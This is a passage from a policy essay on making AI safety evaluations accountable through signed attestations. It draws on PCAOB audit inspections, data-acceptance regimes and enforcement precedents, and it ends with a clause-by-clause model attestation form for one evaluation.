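Governments in the Mutual Acceptance of Data system now inspect their own laboratories and check selected finished studies against the raw data. If one country doubts a study from another, it can ask the laboratory's home government to audit it. Teams from other countries periodically evaluate each national inspection program, because foreign regulators have little reason to rely on a laboratory's signature if they don't trust the inspectors who monitor it.

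Government AI institutes have made only a modest start on anything similar. By 2024, the AI Security Institute had begun joint testing with its American counterpart. Joint testing helps two institutes check whether they get the same results, but it doesn't show whether a private laboratory in either country keeps honest records. A country that wants others to accept its AI evaluations will probably have to let foreign inspectors see how it supervises those evaluations.

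### What inspectors find in signed audits

The PCAOB has inspected signed audits since Congress created it in 2002. It visits firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and at least every three years otherwise. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm signed its opinion without gathering enough evidence to support it. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest rates.

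| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

When inspectors find a deficiency in an audit, the company's accounts may still be right. Inspectors can establish that a partner signed without enough evidence, but they often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong, because they see only what the auditor kept and what the company published. An inspector of AI safety evaluations would be in the same position.

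The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) illustrates the kinds of problems inspections find. In one audit, Deloitte had tested too small a sample of a business unit's revenue. An AI signatory makes the same mistake by regrading 30 transcripts and declaring the grades sound. A special team also looked at audits in which Deloitte had sent work to offshore service centers or was not the lead auditor. An AI inspector should likewise focus on work where one organization relied on another.

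The rates don't measure the quality of all audits, because inspectors mostly choose those they consider risky. They picked only 12 of Deloitte's 64 at random. None of the 12 had a deficiency of this kind, but the true rate among Deloitte's audits could be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. An AI regulator that wants to know how often signed results are unsupported will need a much larger random sample.

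Results are worse outside the Big Four. The PCAOB found problems in 39% of all the audits it inspected in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) puts the 2025 figure for audits of brokerage firms at 66%. Accountants' audits have these problems despite generations of licensing, detailed standards and personal liability, so a regulator should expect new AI auditors to do no better at first.

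### An auditor of auditors

In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, questions whether the Big Four's recent improvement is real. He calculates that the combined rate would have fallen to between 14% and 17%, not 8%, if the earlier trend had continued. He puts the odds that luck alone explains the fall from 2024 at 1 in 14,000.

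EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Kramer suspects that the regulator, the PCAOB, has grown lax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private, so the public can't tell whether the board removed any. Kramer admits he is speculating. His calculation also can't rule out a change in which audits the inspectors chose, and the PCAOB warns against comparing years. Still, it is a serious weakness that outsiders can't tell whether audits have improved or inspections have become less strict.

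Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the PCAOB. This supervisory body would be a nonprofit that writes standards for AI auditors, subject to final government approval. The nonprofit form is meant to let it update its rules as fast as the industry changes its models, while government approval makes the rules legitimate.

If developers choose and pay their auditors, such a body is needed to notice when an auditor becomes too agreeable. The PCAOB's troubles suggest some additions to the design. The body should publish how many draft findings it dropped and why, and choose a fixed share of its inspections at random so that results are comparable from year to year. Its budget should not depend on yearly approval by officials who may want it to say less. With these changes, outsiders could see when political pressure was affecting the body, though it would not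 be immune to that pressure.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) describes California's approach as trusting developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. It concludes that the state will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents. Much of the verification is not yet in place. The state's registry of auditors and its designated verifiers will help from 2028 or 2029, but registering auditors does not mean inspecting their work.

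### Sanctions that reach whoever misled

Inspection gives the regulator accurate information, but without sanctions the people inspected have no reason to change. PCAOB enforcement has weakened lately. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 28 audit-related actions completed in 2025 before the board's chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year. More than 98% of the year's penalties came before she left.

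Sanctions also have to reach the right person. In 2022 NYDFS fined Carnival, a cruise company licensed to sell insurance in New York, $5 million over cybersecurity failures, and found that its compliance certificates for three years had been improper. The company paid the fine, not the people who had signed the certificates. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement with the Justice Department, and prosecutors charged one individual, a technical pilot, with deceiving the FAA. A jury acquitted him in 2022, and none of the executives who had set the aircraft's schedule and budget stood trial.

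For AI evaluations, the person who misled the regulator might be a contractor who deleted runs, a manager who cut a warning or an auditor who didn't read the file. A regulator that can fine only the developer can't penalize the contractor or the auditor. It may not need heavy new penalties, though. The FDA can disqualify a laboratory and refuse to consider its studies, and in 2019 the FAA took back Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. Both are precedents for a temporary ban on signing, which an AI regulator could apply to laboratories as well as individuals.

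### Whether it is too early to sign

A regulator could meet all eight conditions and still be relying on a bad test. In its early guidance, the AI Security Institute called the science "too nascent" for certification. It also acknowledged that it couldn't claim to have drawn out everything a model could do, and it warned against strong conclusions from automated tests alone. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives measurements such as how much longer its experts needed to get past one model's safeguards than another's. The Institute continues to test new models, including Mythos 5.2, but does not certify them as safe.

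BSA, a software trade group that is among the critics of early regulation, told MLex that standards were still developing and objected to a separate California regime. A more worrying objection is that a signature could make readers less critical. An unsigned system card looks like a company's own account of itself. Once it carries an auditor's name and a state form, people may stop asking whether the test was any good, so signing a weak test could do more harm than leaving it unsigned.

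A signature can vouch for what was tested and found without certifying that the model is safe. A signer needs only honest records, not a mature science of evaluation, to state that "The model failed all 400 attempts under this method, and I regraded 149 of them." The Institute itself thought independent evaluations were valuable well before they could certify anything, because they check companies' claims and push developers to improve. Regulators also can't wait for better tests before they rely on anything. They already read system cards, and no particular person is currently accountable for what is in them.

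The reply is stronger for statements about procedure and results than for statements about risk. A regulator that demanded a signature under "This model can't help make a biological weapon" would get either refusals to sign or signatures that create false confidence. So regulators should require signatures only on narrow statements until the tests improve.

The remaining danger is that people will read a signature on one test result as a statement that the whole model is safe. A regulator can measure this cheaply by showing the signed page to a few hundred customers, officials and journalists and asking what the signer is vouching for. If a third of them answer that the model is safe, the form needs rewriting. The regulator should also forbid developers from advertising a model as "certified" on the basis of one signed test.

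### A model attestation

The form below covers one evaluation. The head of evaluations signs clauses 1 to 7, and the chief executive signs clause 8. An outside lead auditor could sign the first seven instead, adding who paid for the audit and who could change the text. Anyone who can't truthfully sign a clause crosses it out and writes down why. The regulator treats a crossed-out clause as a reason to ask questions, not as an automatic failure.

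| Clause | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| 1. This statement covers [model], snapshot [hash], with [safeguards on or off]. [Names] tested it for [capability] on [dates]. | It ties the signature to one version of the model. The hash would have exposed the mix-up over snapshots in the Mythos 5.1 tests. |
| 2. Using [method], the model succeeded in [number] of [number] attempts. The threshold, fixed on [date], reads: [full text]. The result is [above or below] it. | The reader sees the count as well as the verdict. The date shows whether the developer set the threshold before the test, and the full text stops people from assuming a different definition. |
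| 3. I [supervised the test, regraded a random sample of (number) transcripts, or read the full report]. I relied on the attached statements from [names], and asked each of them about problems and objections. | It discloses how the signatory knows. One who read only a summary has to admit it or lie, and an inspector can compare the answer with access logs. |
| 4. Based on my knowledge after these inquiries, clauses 1 to 3 are correct and omit nothing that would change a reader's view, except: [each fact and its likely effect]. | A careful signatory whom somebody deceived has not signed a falsehood. Tying the knowledge to inquiries removes the advantage of not asking. Each exception must be specific, so a general remark that tests have limits doesn't count. |
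| 5. This statement does not mean that the model is safe, or that it would fail under a different method. | It tells a hurried reader what the signature leaves out. The regulator should print it in the same size of type as the result. |
| 6. The developer will keep the model, transcripts, logs and excluded runs for five years. The people named above have agreed to answer the regulator's questions. | An inspector can rerun the test and question whoever ran it. The signatory should have those agreements in writing before signing. |
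| 7. This statement lapses on [date], or sooner if the model, its tools or its safeguards change materially. If I learn that it is wrong, or that a better method gives a different result, I will tell the regulator within seven days. | The result can't outlive the model it describes. The duty to report covers honest results that later research overturns, as well as mistakes. |
| 8. I have read clauses 1 to 7 and every exception. I approve [decision] because [reasons]. I know of no pressure on anyone to change this statement. | The chief executive answers for the decision and for the conditions in which others signed, but does not claim to have checked the biology. If the head of evaluations refused to sign, the chief executive must state that here, with the reasons given for refusing. |
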